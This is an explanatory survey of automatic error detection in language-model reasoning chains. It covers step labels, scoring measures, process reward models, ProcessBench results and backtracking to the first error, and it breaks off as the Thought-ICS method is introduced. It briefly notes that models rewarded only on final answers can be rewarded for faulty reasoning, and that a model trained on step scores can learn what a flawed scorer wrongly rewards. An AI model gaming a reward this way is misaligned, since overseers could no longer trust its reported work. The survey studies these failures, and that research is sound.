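# Automatic detection of weak steps in AI reasoning, and the search for better paths

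## What a weak step is and how a checker is scored

Large language models often work through a problem in writing before they give an answer. Automatic error detection uses software to search that writing for steps that are wrong or not supported by anything before them. Some systems then return to a point before the mistake and have the model try another approach, or give the model the criticism and ask it to revise. Researchers have applied these methods to school arithmetic, olympiad proofs, legal citations, hardware code and the action logs of software agents. A developer might use the results to choose among candidate solutions, train the next model, or show a human reviewer where to look first.

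A correct final answer is weak evidence that the working behind it is sound. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROCESSBENCH*, had experts mark the earliest error in 3,400 machine-written maths solutions. Among solutions with correct final answers, a faulty step appeared in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems and 51.8% of those for problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection. A mathematical proof has no short final answer to compare. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) adds that when people use the working itself, for debugging or teaching, one bad step can do damage even if the answer is right.

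### From text to steps

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text so far. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, distinguish the query, the reasoning trace and the answer. The trace, or reasoning chain, is the sequence of steps a model writes on the way to an answer, a proof or an action. A false statement in the chain becomes part of the text that later tokens depend on.

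Solutions in ProcessBench average between five and nine steps. Current reasoning models write far more. *TuringSpace* (2026) tests models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots. Failed attempts by three models contained a median of 11,600 tokens of reasoning, and the longest contained about 202,000. The researchers first cut the text into numbered segments, a median of 217 per attempt, to locate the mistaken belief behind each failure.

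Nothing in the raw text reliably marks where one step ends and the next begins. *TRACES* (2026) lists four families of cutting methods (by token or sentence, by paragraph, at special markers or points of high uncertainty, and by asking a model to do it) and finds no agreed definition of a step. Most researchers cut at blank lines, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026). *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) tests that rule by having three language models vote on whether the meaning shifts at 200 blank lines from each of two collections of chains. They found a shift at 33.5% of the blank lines in one collection and 28.0% in the other, compared with 2.5% and 1.0% of comparison spans inside a step. So cutting at blank lines misses few real breaks, but roughly two in three cuts interrupt a continuing thought. *StepWiser* (2025) describes a typical result, in which the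 explanation ends up in one piece and its equation in the next, and neither gives a judge much to assess.

A model asked to split a solution into steps may also change its content. Zheng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model, re-paragraph the solutions in their benchmark, and it altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of them. The risk is greater on much longer chains, and *Reasoning Jury* also warns that a model may place the cuts differently on each run. Where the cuts fall affects every score that counts steps, since a checker (any automatic system that judges steps or whole chains) with a fixed rate of false alarms per step will raise twice as many false alarms on a chain cut into twice as many steps.

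### Wrong, unsupported, influential

One problem in ProcessBench is to find the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answered with a chain that begins as follows, with steps numbered from zero as in the benchmark.

- Step 0: Cosine has a period of 360°.
- Step 1: 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
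- Step 3: Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

The experts marked step 2 as the earliest error. It is easy to miss because the graph of cosine is symmetric about 180°, but the formula for that symmetry is cos θ = cos(360° − θ). The formula in the chain fails for almost every angle. At θ = 30°, for example, the left side is √3/2 and the right side is −√3/2. With the correct formula, cos 208° becomes cos 152°, so n = 152. The chain's formula leads instead to 28°, whose cosine has the right size but the wrong sign.

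A step is *wrong* when it states something false about the problem, the subject matter or the chain's own earlier results. Annotators for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) followed much the same rule. Under that rule, trying an approach and then dropping it is not an error, but a false calculation that leads to dropping it is.

A step is *unsupported* when it does not follow from the steps before it or from the source it relies on, even if it is true. If the model had jumped from step 1 straight to n = 152, it would have been right without showing why. Graders disagree about how much justification to require. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *HARD2VERIFY*, require every step to be both correct and sufficiently supported, as at a mathematical olympiad. Lafuente-Mercado,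 Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, take their labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and their method can mark a true step as incorrect because its justification is inadequate.

A *weak step* is one that is wrong or unsupported, and the *first error* is the earliest weak step in a chain. Lee and Hockenmaier use finer distinctions. For example, the false statement that Albert Einstein died in 1965 is ungrounded if the query gives the year as 1955, and an invalid inference if earlier steps say that he was born in 1879 and died at 76. They also include coherence, which a step lacks when it uses something the chain never introduced, such as an unexplained number. Because these criteria are independent, a checker that does well on one may do badly on another.

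An *influential step* is one whose replacement would change the likely answer, whether or not the step is correct. Step 2 of the cosine chain is wrong and influential, because using the correct formula there would lead to 152. In the repaired chain, step 2 is correct and just as influential, because using the false formula would make the answer wrong. If step 1 had included the false remark that 208° lies in the second quadrant (it lies in the third), that remark would have had almost no influence, because no later step uses it. Researchers search for influential steps by having the model rewrite parts of a chain or by perturbing them, and such a search returns correct steps along with wrong ones. How precisely it can locate influence also depends on how the chain is divided into steps. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) merged longer chains down to 100 steps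 to keep the computation manageable.

Influence also differs from what Lee and Hockenmaier call utility, often measured as the chance of reaching the *correct* answer from a given step. A step can have high utility and no influence if the model would have reached the same correct answer without it.

### After the first error

Step 3 of the cosine chain is true in isolation, because cos(−28°) equals cos 28°. But the chain got −28° from the false formula in step 2, so step 3 could reasonably be labeled either sound or faulty. The same doubt arises in an example from Zheng and colleagues, where a chain computes x = 2 when the true value is 3, then does correct algebra with the 2.

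One convention avoids the question by marking only the first error. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label maths solutions only up to that point, which kept labelling costs down and simplified the comparison with models that learn from final answers alone. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) deleted the rest of the chain after the first error.

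The other convention marks everything derived from the error as wrong. Pandit and colleagues adopt it, following competitions that give full points only to an entirely correct solution. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues go further and label every step after the first failure incorrect, even if it does not use the failed step.

Neither convention works well for chains that recover from a mistake. Suppose the model had stopped after step 3, tried 30° in its formula, seen the mistake and switched to the correct identity. A first-error label would ignore the recovery, and a blanket label would mark it as incorrect. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) counts a later step as incorrect if it builds on the mistake, and as correct if it repairs the mistake or opens a new, error-free approach. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, a step that only restates the current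 position can pass, but one that uses the earlier mistake to rule out an answer fails. Annotators for *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) split each step into premise and conclusion so that they could record a bad inference separately from a good inference on a bad premise. *BioPRM* (2026), which covers laboratory protocols, does not automatically label the steps downstream of an error as incorrect.

These choices affect the scores. A checker that flags only step 2 gets a perfect score under the first-error convention, but it catches only one of the two faulty steps if step 3 also counts. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had this problem with PRMBench, a benchmark whose default score treats only the erroneous steps themselves as incorrect. They had instructed models to mark all later steps as incorrect too, and the default score would have penalised every model for complying, so they reported accuracy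 on the first error instead. The convention also affects how frequent errors appear to be. Hard2Verify labels 780 of its 1,860 steps (42%) as incorrect, including steps whose only fault is that they build on an earlier error.

### Four measures

Once every step has a label, four numbers describe a checker's performance. Some papers call sound steps "positive" and others call faulty steps "positive", so the same number appears under different names.

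| Measure | Formula | Name if "positive" means sound | Name if "positive" means faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | faulty steps flagged ÷ all faulty steps | true negative rate | recall, true positive rate |
| False-alarm rate | sound steps flagged ÷ all sound steps | false negative rate | false positive rate |
| Precision | faulty steps flagged ÷ all steps flagged | negative predictive value | precision |
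| Balanced F1 | 2 × D × S ÷ (D + S) | balanced F1 | balanced F1 |

In the last row, D is the detection rate and S is the share of sound steps that the checker passes, which equals 1 minus the false-alarm rate. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of D and S, so it is low if either one is low.

The terms conflict even between papers that use the same data. Pandit and colleagues treat sound steps as positive, as does *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark of proof writing and proof checking. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) test their method on Hard2Verify but treat the presence of an error as positive. A "false positive" is therefore a missed error in the first two papers and a false alarm in the third. "F1" usually means the harmonic mean of precision and recall in machine learning, but Zheng and colleagues use it for what Pandit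 and colleagues later called balanced F1.

Balanced F1 prevents a checker from earning a good score by always giving the same verdict. A checker that accepts everything has D = 0 and S = 1, so its balanced F1 is 2 × 0 × 1 ÷ (0 + 1) = 0. One that rejects everything has D = 1 and S = 0 and also scores zero. By contrast, if 95% of steps are sound, a checker that accepts everything has a plain accuracy of 95%. Its balanced accuracy, the ordinary average of D and S, is 50%. On the steps of Hard2Verify, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, reached a balanced accuracy of 54.3 but a balanced F1 of only 18.4. Together, these figures imply that it accepted about 98% of the sound steps and caught about a tenth of the faulty ones.

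All four measures can also be calculated per chain, but the results are not comparable with per-step results. On ProcessBench, a checker that recognizes a chain as faulty but flags the wrong step is scored as a miss. If a single flag is enough to reject a chain, longer sound chains are more likely to be rejected. A checker that has an independent 10% chance of flagging each sound step will reject about 65% of sound ten-step chains (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

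### When errors are rare

Precision, unlike balanced F1, depends on how common errors are. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 steps are faulty, and that a checker has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It flags 40 of the 50 faulty steps and 95 of the 950 sound ones. Only 40 of its 135 flags are correct, so its precision is about 30%, even though its balanced F1 is 85%.

Even if the checker caught all 50 faulty steps, its precision would rise only to 34%. For half of the original checker's flags to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 4%. On the mix of steps in Hard2Verify, the original checker would make 624 true and 108 false flags, a precision of 85%. Benchmark designers tend to include plenty of errors because a test needs them, so precision on a benchmark is a poor guide to precision on work that is mostly sound.

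### Where the errors and the labels come from

Natural errors, which a model makes while trying to solve a problem, take a lot of work to find and label. Planting errors in correct work is easier, but the two kinds are not equally hard to catch. In the cosine chain, the natural error is a false formula attached to a true sentence, while a planted error might change 208° to 218° in step 1, which simple subtraction would expose.

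The cleanest comparison of real and planted errors comes from *RTLReviewBench* (2026), in which twelve language models reviewed hardware designs written as code, with both kinds of bug in the same designs. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones, plausibly because a planted bug changes one visible symbol, while a real bug sits in code that a model generated to look right. The rate at which the reviewers rejected correct designs barely differed (22% and 21%), so planted bugs inflated the detection rate but had little effect on false alarms.

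*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) reports a larger gap for database queries written by a model. Using checks by a language-model judge, the system withheld 70–90% of answers with planted errors but only 43.7% of answers the model got wrong on its own. This comparison is rougher than the hardware one because the researchers planted only the kinds of error on their own checklist, and the system was already withholding a third or more of the answers before the researchers altered them.

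Incomplete labels inflate a checker's false-alarm count, because a real error that annotators missed counts as a false alarm when the checker flags it. Barkallah and colleagues face this problem with 100 mathematics papers whose only labelled errors are the 109 that the papers' authors later disclosed, so they treat the unmatched flags as an upper bound on false alarms. Evidence of how often this happens has to come from outside reasoning. *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026), on finding biomedical concepts in text, reports a manual review of 104 apparent false positives, in which 17.3% had support in the passage but were missing from the reference labels. The sample covered only 20 passages, and the share in mathematical proofs could be quite different.

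Suppose that 20 of the 950 steps counted as sound in the worked example are actually faulty, and that the checker catches 80% of those too. It then flags 149 steps, 56 of them correctly. Only 40 of those flags appear correct under the incomplete labels, so the checker's precision appears to be 27% when it is actually 38%.

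## Models trained to score each step, from PRM800K to ProcessBench

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model retrained to score each step of a solution. An outcome reward model gives the whole solution a single score, usually an estimate of whether the final answer is right. The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores that measure how well it has done.

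Zheng and colleagues built a typical PRM from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an open maths model with about 7 billion parameters. They replaced the layer that predicts the next token with a small classifier. At the line break after each step, the classifier outputs the probability that the step is sound. Training adjusts the network so that these outputs match the labels on a set of steps as closely as possible. Each score applies to a prefix, the part of the chain up to that point, because the model has no access to later text.

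A program identifies the first error by going through the scores in order and stopping at the first one below a threshold. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows its own PRM's output for a solution from ProcessBench. The problem is to find the smallest possible sum of distinct positive integers whose product is 84. The PRM outputs the probability of an error, so each score below is 1 minus that probability.

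- Step 1 factorises 84 as 2² × 3 × 7. Score: 0.82.
- Step 2 takes out the 7 and factorises the remaining 12 as 2² × 3. Score: 0.97.
- Step 3 chooses the numbers 7, 2, 2 and 3. Score: 0.16.
- Step 4 adds them and gives the answer 14. Score: 0.06.

With a threshold of 0.5, the first error is step 3, which uses 2 twice although the numbers must be distinct. The human experts marked the same step. The answer is still correct because the distinct numbers 3, 4 and 7 also multiply to 84 and add up to 14.

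Choosing the threshold requires labelled data. For PRMs whose scores have no fixed scale, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on grade-school problems and used it for the other sets. But a poorly chosen threshold explains little of the weakness they found. When they used the best threshold for each set of problems with Skywork-PRM-7B, an open PRM, its balanced F1 on one olympiad-level set rose only from 22.9 to 27.1.

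### Labels from people

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, the first large set of step labels, along with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It contains more than 800,000 human judgments on steps of machine-written solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Each step is labeled 1, 0 or −1. In *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) interpret 1 as correct and useful, 0 as correct but not the best move, and −1 as wrong.

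The middle label, 0, is awkward to use when training an error detector because a step that only restates the problem contains no error but makes no progress. Zheng and colleagues counted steps labeled either 1 or 0 as correct when they trained their PRM, so its score reflects only errors. Pala and colleagues argue that most PRMs combine correctness and progress into one score, which makes them worse at assessing both.

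PRM800K also contains almost nothing about how a chain recovers from an error, because labelling stopped at the first one. In addition, a single model wrote all the solutions, but a checker in use will have to score work in many styles.

### Labels from rollouts

Human labels are expensive, and Math-Shepherd, a method and dataset that Wang and colleagues published in 2024, does without them. It needs only problems with known answers. For each prefix, a language model writes K completions, called rollouts, and a program counts how many arrive at the known answer:

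label of step t = successful rollouts from the prefix ending at t ÷ K

Suppose K is 8 and a solution has three steps. Six rollouts succeed from the end of step 1, five from the end of step 2 and none from the end of step 3. A "soft" label is the share of rollouts that succeed, which gives 0.75, 0.625 and 0. A "hard" label marks a step as sound if any rollout succeeds, which gives 1, 1 and 0. Under either rule, the third step looks like the first error. The drop from six successes to five could easily be chance, because with eight samples and a true success rate of 70%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points.

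A score of zero doesn't prove that a step is wrong. Suppose step 3 is correct but leaves a hard calculation, which the completing model gets right only one time in ten. All eight rollouts then fail with a probability of 0.9⁸, or about 43%, in which case the correct step is labeled as wrong. Strong models can cause the opposite error. If step 2 contains a mistake that the completing model notices and repairs in five of its eight attempts, the step gets a score of 0.625 and a hard label of "correct". Rollouts measure promise, the chance of reaching the right answer from a given point, which depends on which model finishes the solution and how much work is left.

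A better completing model would not help with the chain about 84. A rollout from step 3 can add 7, 2, 2 and 3 to get 14. One that avoids the repeated 2 by switching to 3, 4 and 7 also gets 14. Nearly every rollout succeeds, so the faulty step gets a label close to 1.

Several groups have tried to make rollout labels more accurate without changing what they measure. Jia and colleagues compared three labeling methods by training PRMs on the same Qwen base model. The PRM trained on plain Math-Shepherd labels averaged 27.8 on ProcessBench. SCAN, which corrects the labels for how confident the completing model is on each problem, raised the average to 29.1. OmegaPRM, which uses a tree search to choose where to run rollouts, raised it to 30.8. These gains of one to three points suggest that sampling noise is the smaller part of the problem with rollout labels.

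### The ProcessBench results

Until late 2024, researchers mostly judged a PRM by best-of-N selection. A generator writes N solutions to each problem, the PRM picks the one it rates highest, and its score is the share of picks with the right answer. Zheng and colleagues objected that this score depends heavily on the generator and does not show whether the PRM has found any errors. In December 2024 they released ProcessBench, which tests error detection directly. For each solution, the model being tested must identify the earliest step with an error or report that there is none.

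The 3,400 solutions come from twelve open models and four sets of problems: 400 from GSM8K (grade-school level) and 1,000 each from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Half the solutions in each set have the right final answer. Three people with doctoral-level mathematical training read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined them until three had given the same verdict. The team discarded about 30% of the material because no three of the five readers agreed. Annotators hesitated so much over hard problems that the team gave them the reference solutions.

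The first three readers did not always agree, even on the solutions that the team kept. They were unanimous on 95.9% of the error-free GSM8K solutions but only 47.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions with errors. ProcessBench scores therefore reflect performance on errors that experts can agree on. A PRM in practical use would also have to score solutions like those the team discarded, and these data don't show how well it would do so.

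The table gives the hardest set in detail. F1 is balanced F1 per solution, and the other figures are in per cent.

| Checker | Errors located, Omni-MATH | Sound solutions flagged, Omni-MATH | F1, Omni-MATH | Average F1, all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B (rollout labels) | 14.2 | 27.0 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K (human labels) | 29.8 | 13.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o (prompted critic) | 45.2 | 34.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
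| QwQ-32B-Preview (prompted critic) | 55.7 | 32.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini (prompted critic) | 74.8 | 8.3 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

A critic is a language model that judges a chain in words and says what is wrong with it. The three critics in the table had instructions but no special training for the task. Zheng and colleagues attribute the critics' lead to being able to reason at length before giving a verdict, whereas a PRM has to produce its number in a single pass. This reasoning takes more computing time. GPT-4o still flagged a third of the sound olympiad-level solutions, more than either PRM did.

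All of these models are now old, and their ranking is useful mainly as evidence about labels. The PRM trained on human labels had nearly twice the average score of the one trained on rollout labels. Those two PRMs have different base models, but Jia and colleagues report that the same Qwen model scored 27.8 with Math-Shepherd's labels and 56.5 with PRM800K's.

A month later the Qwen team at Alibaba, which had also built ProcessBench, followed this up in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). Jia and colleagues reprint its breakdown for a Qwen PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels. The model located 46.4% of the errors on GSM8K. On Omni-MATH it approved almost everything, locating only 4.0% of the errors while passing 95.0% of the sound solutions. Lenient labels would produce that result, since a hard label marks a step correct if even one rollout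 from it succeeds.

The Qwen team's remedy was consensus filtering, which keeps an automatically labelled solution only if the rollouts and a language-model judge agree. Pala and colleagues report that the resulting model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, was trained on roughly 1.5 million automatic annotations and averages 73.5 on ProcessBench. With 7 billion parameters, it scores well above GPT-4o on this test. Some of the gain may come from the judge's own skill, passed to the PRM through the labels the judge approves.

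Pala and colleagues came close with less data by separating the two questions that PRM800K's labels had mixed. Their PathFinder-PRM-7B first predicts whether a step contains a mathematical error and whether it contradicts the problem or an earlier step. A second pass uses those predictions to produce the overall score. When trained only on PRM800K's solutions, with a language model sorting the errors by type, it beat the plain PRM trained on the same data by 6.7 points. It averaged 69.5 when trained on about 400,000 samples, including some filtered rollout data. All these scorers do much worse on full proofs by frontier models (covered in a later section).

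### Right answers through wrong steps

Like the solution to the 84 problem, many solutions in ProcessBench reach the right answer despite a faulty step. The share of right-answer solutions with such errors was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The share rose with difficulty for every model that wrote solutions, and no model was much worse than the others. Zheng and colleagues concluded that training a model on rewards for the final answer alone will reward a good deal of faulty reasoning.

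Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, measured how often a newer model reaches the right answer through wrong steps. They took 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning mode off, to problems from a common training set, and had a language-model judge assess every step. Of the 388 solutions with the right answer, 194 contained at least one step that the judge called wrong. The judge called 350 of the 1,928 steps in those 388 solutions wrong, or 18.2%.

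Solutions with wrong final answers provide a partial check on the judge. If the answer key is right, each must contain a mistake, yet the judge passed every step in 18 of the 609. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 hard competition problems that Xie and colleagues used to compare three models, it passed every step in 11 of 59 such solutions. The judge presumably misses errors in right-answer solutions too, so the estimate of half could be too low. False alarms would inflate it, and this check cannot detect them.

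Xie and colleagues then used step judgments to train the model. Their judge works from a checklist written for each problem, ties each item to a particular step, and rewards or penalises only the tokens of that step. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 72.5%, compared with 69.0% when the checklist score was applied to the whole solution. On AIME 2025, the judge found no wrong steps in the trained model's 14 solutions with correct answers. It also found none in 3 of the 16 solutions with wrong answers, so the result for the 14 is weaker evidence that their steps were all correct.

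The most extreme result comes from geometry. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) gave a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen model a precise description of each problem's figure and premises, and had it write 16 derivations, each ending in a number. On their 441 hard problems, a single attempt reached the right number 24.2% of the time, and at least one of the 16 did so on 68.9% of the problems. They then audited one right-answer derivation from each of 195 problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged whether the premises supported each derivation, without being told whether the answer was correct. It accepted 12, rejected 181 and was uncertain about 2.

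This evidence is weaker the more often GPT-5.4 rejects sound derivations. Yue and Qu had a second model, Claude Fable 5, review 34 of the verdicts, and it agreed with 33. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 they checked. Yue and Qu say that these reviews, which covered selected groups of verdicts, do not estimate the critic's accuracy over the whole set. Both language models may also reject derivations that a geometer would consider sufficiently justified.

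Even if the 20 human reviews had been a random sample of the rejections, perfect agreement would still be consistent with up to about 14% of rejections being mistaken, at 95% confidence. Reinstating 14% of the 181 would raise the number of accepted derivations from 12 to about 37, or 19% of the total. It therefore seems fairly safe to conclude that most of these derivations were unsupported, but not to rely on the exact figure of 6%.

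The figure can't be assumed to hold for other models or subjects. The generator was small, and most of the problems were ones that a specialised geometry solver had failed to solve. The generator was also trained on derivations selected for their correct answers, the practice that Zheng and colleagues warned about. When a question has a numerical answer, a flawed derivation can reach it by chance, which isn't possible when the question asks for a proof.

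### Learning step scores from final answers

Final answers are easy to check, so researchers keep looking for ways to derive step scores from them without rollouts. Jia and colleagues start from the principle that a chain is correct if and only if every step in it is correct. A wrong answer then means that at least one prefix contains an error, but the label does not identify which one. In machine learning, this is called multiple instance learning. The same problem arises with medical scans when a doctor labels the whole image as diseased and the program has to work out which patch shows the disease.

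The PRM gives each prefix t a probability of error, p_t. A pooling formula combines these into one probability for the chain, and training pushes that combined figure towards 1 if the final answer was wrong and towards 0 if it was right:

P(chain) = Σ w_t p_t, where w_t = e^(p_t/α) ÷ Σ_j e^(p_j/α)

The weights w_t add up to 1 and are larger for prefixes that look more suspect, and the constant α sets how much larger. The error probabilities for the 84 chain are 0.18, 0.03, 0.84 and 0.94. Their plain average is 0.50 and their maximum is 0.94. The formula gives 0.65 with α = 1 and 0.91 with α = 0.1.

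Jia and colleagues first tried taking the maximum, the most literal version of the principle, but the PRM soon gave useful scores only for the last step. The last prefix contains the entire solution, so a model can predict the chain's label from it and leave every earlier value near zero. The softer weights give every prefix some of the training signal.

Jia and colleagues also prove that, with α small enough, the true step labels are the unique best solution to this training problem. The proof requires that every chain is correctly labelled as containing an error or not, and that no group of sound prefixes occurs almost exclusively in faulty chains. Hard problems can violate the second condition, because if the generator never solves a problem, all its sound opening steps appear in chains labelled as failures.

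The method averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 27.8 for rollout labels on the same solutions. The gain was smallest on GSM8K (6.5 points) and largest on MATH (17.6 points). On Omni-MATH the score rose from 8.1 to 19.9, but the method located only 11.3% of the errors there and scored lower than two competing methods. The method still depended on some step labels, because Jia and colleagues chose α based on the method's score on ProcessBench's MATH problems.

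As Jia and colleagues acknowledge, the first condition of the proof fails when a chain reaches a right answer through wrong steps. If the 84 chain were in the training data, its correct answer would push the combined 0.65 towards 0, mostly by lowering the values of steps 3 and 4, which are rightly high. Jia and colleagues' trained model flags step 3 anyway, presumably because repeated numbers and similar slips led to wrong answers in enough other chains.

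To measure how much such mislabeling hurts the method, they first built a training set from PRM800K, where human labels guarantee that the "correct" chains have no errors. With a different base model, the average score was 64.3, close to that of a PRM trained on every step label. They then replaced up to 20% of the correct chains with faulty ones still labeled "correct". At 20%, the score fell slightly, to 62.0.

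That test varies the share of faulty chains among those labelled correct, but its range is too narrow. The ProcessBench experts measured this share at 18.8% for MATH, which the test covers, and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, which is far beyond its range. The substituted chains also appear to contain ordinary errors, of kinds that are still labelled wrong in other chains in the data. Real errors in chains that reach the right answer are likely to be more uniform, such as a lucky guess presented as a deduction. If a certain kind of gap hardly ever changes the answer, training on answers does not teach a model to mark it as wrong. The assumption therefore works reasonably well on school and standard competition problems, but it is weakest on the hard problems for which people most want a checker.

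Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, drop the idea that an error is permanent. Their PRM keeps a running probability, g, that the derivation is currently free of unresolved errors. At each step it estimates a break probability b, that the step spoils a sound derivation, and a repair probability r, that the step mends a spoiled one:

g after the step = g before × (1 − b) + (1 − g before) × r

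Suppose g is 0.95 and the next step has b = 0.8 and r = 0.1. Then g falls to 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.20. If the following step is likely to correct the mistake, with b = 0.05 and r = 0.7, g rises to about 0.75. The final answer supplies a label only for the last value of g, but each value depends on the one before, so training passes information from that label back to earlier steps. Human step labels, where they exist, set the values in between.

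This removes one conflict, since a chain can contain an error, repair it and end correctly without any label being false. The 84 chain is still a problem because no step repairs the repeated 2, yet the final state is labeled sound because the answer is correct. The model can fit that label only by underestimating the break at step 3 or by predicting a repair at step 4 that didn't happen.

Gan and colleagues reduce such cases by using answer-labelled solutions that a language-model judge had already filtered, partly to remove those in which the answer and the reasoning disagree. Trained on these solutions and a fifth of PRM800K, their model averaged 65.8 on ProcessBench. It scored 58.3 with the human labels alone and 56.2 with the answer labels alone. The last score is well above the 40.2 of Jia and colleagues, but it also relied on the judge's filtering, and the base models differ. Setting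 every repair probability to zero lowered the score by only 1.3 points, which is unsurprising because ProcessBench only tests whether a model can find the first error.

A third design, from Nikulkov's (2026) *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trains a reward model so that its output after every token predicts the score it will give the finished response. Nikulkov notes that this output estimates the expected outcome, not the quality of the text so far. When the model reads the start of the Fibonacci sequence with 10 in place of 8, its output drops sharply at the 10 and then partly recovers as the later numbers turn out right. An 8-billion-parameter version trained on mathematical solutions with only answer labels averaged 44.9 on ProcessBench. A Qwen PRM trained with step labels reached 78.3, but it has 72 billion parameters, which makes the comparison uneven.

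### Choosing and training with step scores

Promise is a poor guide to where an error lies, but it is useful for choosing among solutions. Gan and colleagues had PRMs pick the best of many solutions from six generators, which on their own were right 64.4% of the time. A PRM trained on human step labels raised that to 69.1%, and one trained with the final result as the label for every step raised it to 73.9%. With answer labels alone, their own model did almost as well at selection as with both kinds of label (74.2% against 74.4%), but it scored 9.6 points lower on ProcessBench.

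Pala and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they used PRMs to choose each next step while a model was writing a solution. PathFinder-PRM-7B led to slightly better results on average than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (48.3 against 46.8), even though it scored lower on ProcessBench. So how well a PRM ranks on error detection doesn't reliably predict how much it will help a generator.

The benefit also shrinks as generators improve. Jia and colleagues compared their PRM's choice among 64 solutions with majority voting, which takes the most common answer and needs no checker. For an old Mistral model, the PRM's choice was correct on 35.4% of the problems and the majority vote on 22.8%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 71.4% and 70.6%.

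Training a model on step scores carries more risk, because the model can learn whatever the scorer wrongly rewards. Gan and colleagues used PRM scores only for problems on which every attempt had failed, where answer checking gives no signal. Reinforcement learning with answer checks alone raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 59.2% to 63.0%. Adding scores from the PRM trained on human labels lowered that to 59.0%, while adding scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM gave 63.3% and adding scores from their own model gave 65.4%.

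## Finding the first mistake and restarting before it, in Thought-ICS

A step score can help a system reject a solution or choose among several, but it does not produce a better one. If a checker can find the first error, the system can return to the step before it (backtracking) and have the model rewrite the rest (resampling). Because language models generate text partly at random, the new continuation may take a different route. The simplest checker to use is the model that wrote the solution, if it can find its own mistakes.

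### Finding and correcting as separate skills

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding errors and correcting them separately. They collected 2,186 reasoning chains that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically and closing brackets in the right order. For four of the tasks, at least three people marked the first error in each chain, with almost perfect agreement. A program did most of the marking for the bracket task.

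The researchers then asked language models, in three different ways, to name the first faulty step or report that there was none. For two of the models, the table gives the percentage of chains on which each was exactly right.

| Way of asking | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chain at once, answer only | 39.8 | 10.4 |
| Each step in turn, yes or no | 52.9 | 14.8 |
| Each step in turn, with written reasoning | 43.4 | 14.3 |

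GPT-4 scored highest of the five models. Written reasoning raised its score from 65% to 91% on tracking shuffled objects but lowered it from 68% to 10% on logical deduction. Asking about every step also led to more false alarms on chains with no mistake. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra question gives the model another chance to raise a false alarm.

To test correction, researchers told PaLM 2 where the marked error was in its own chain. The model kept the earlier steps, tried up to eight times to replace the faulty step with a different one, and then finished the chain. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the model restarted from a random step. Knowing the location helped, although most wrong answers stayed wrong.

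Restarting also made some right answers wrong when the model had reached them through a faulty step. On the object-tracking task, restarting corrected 43.9% of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of right ones. Tyen and colleagues calculate that at those rates, a model with 50% accuracy would improve to 68.6%, but one with 99% accuracy would fall to 92.8%. The 6.7% figure is imprecise because it comes from 3 of 45 chains.

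They also simulated less accurate checkers by replacing some of the true mistake locations with wrong ones. For most tasks, the gains exceeded the losses once about 60–70% of the locations were right. GPT-4 was less accurate than that in 2023, and PaLM 2 correctly located mistakes in its own chains less than a quarter of the time.

### The Thought-ICS loop

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* that models have difficulty locating their mistakes partly because their reasoning is written as one long passage of text. They developed a system called Thought-ICS ("Iterative Correction Sampling of Thoughts") at Meta and Columbia University.

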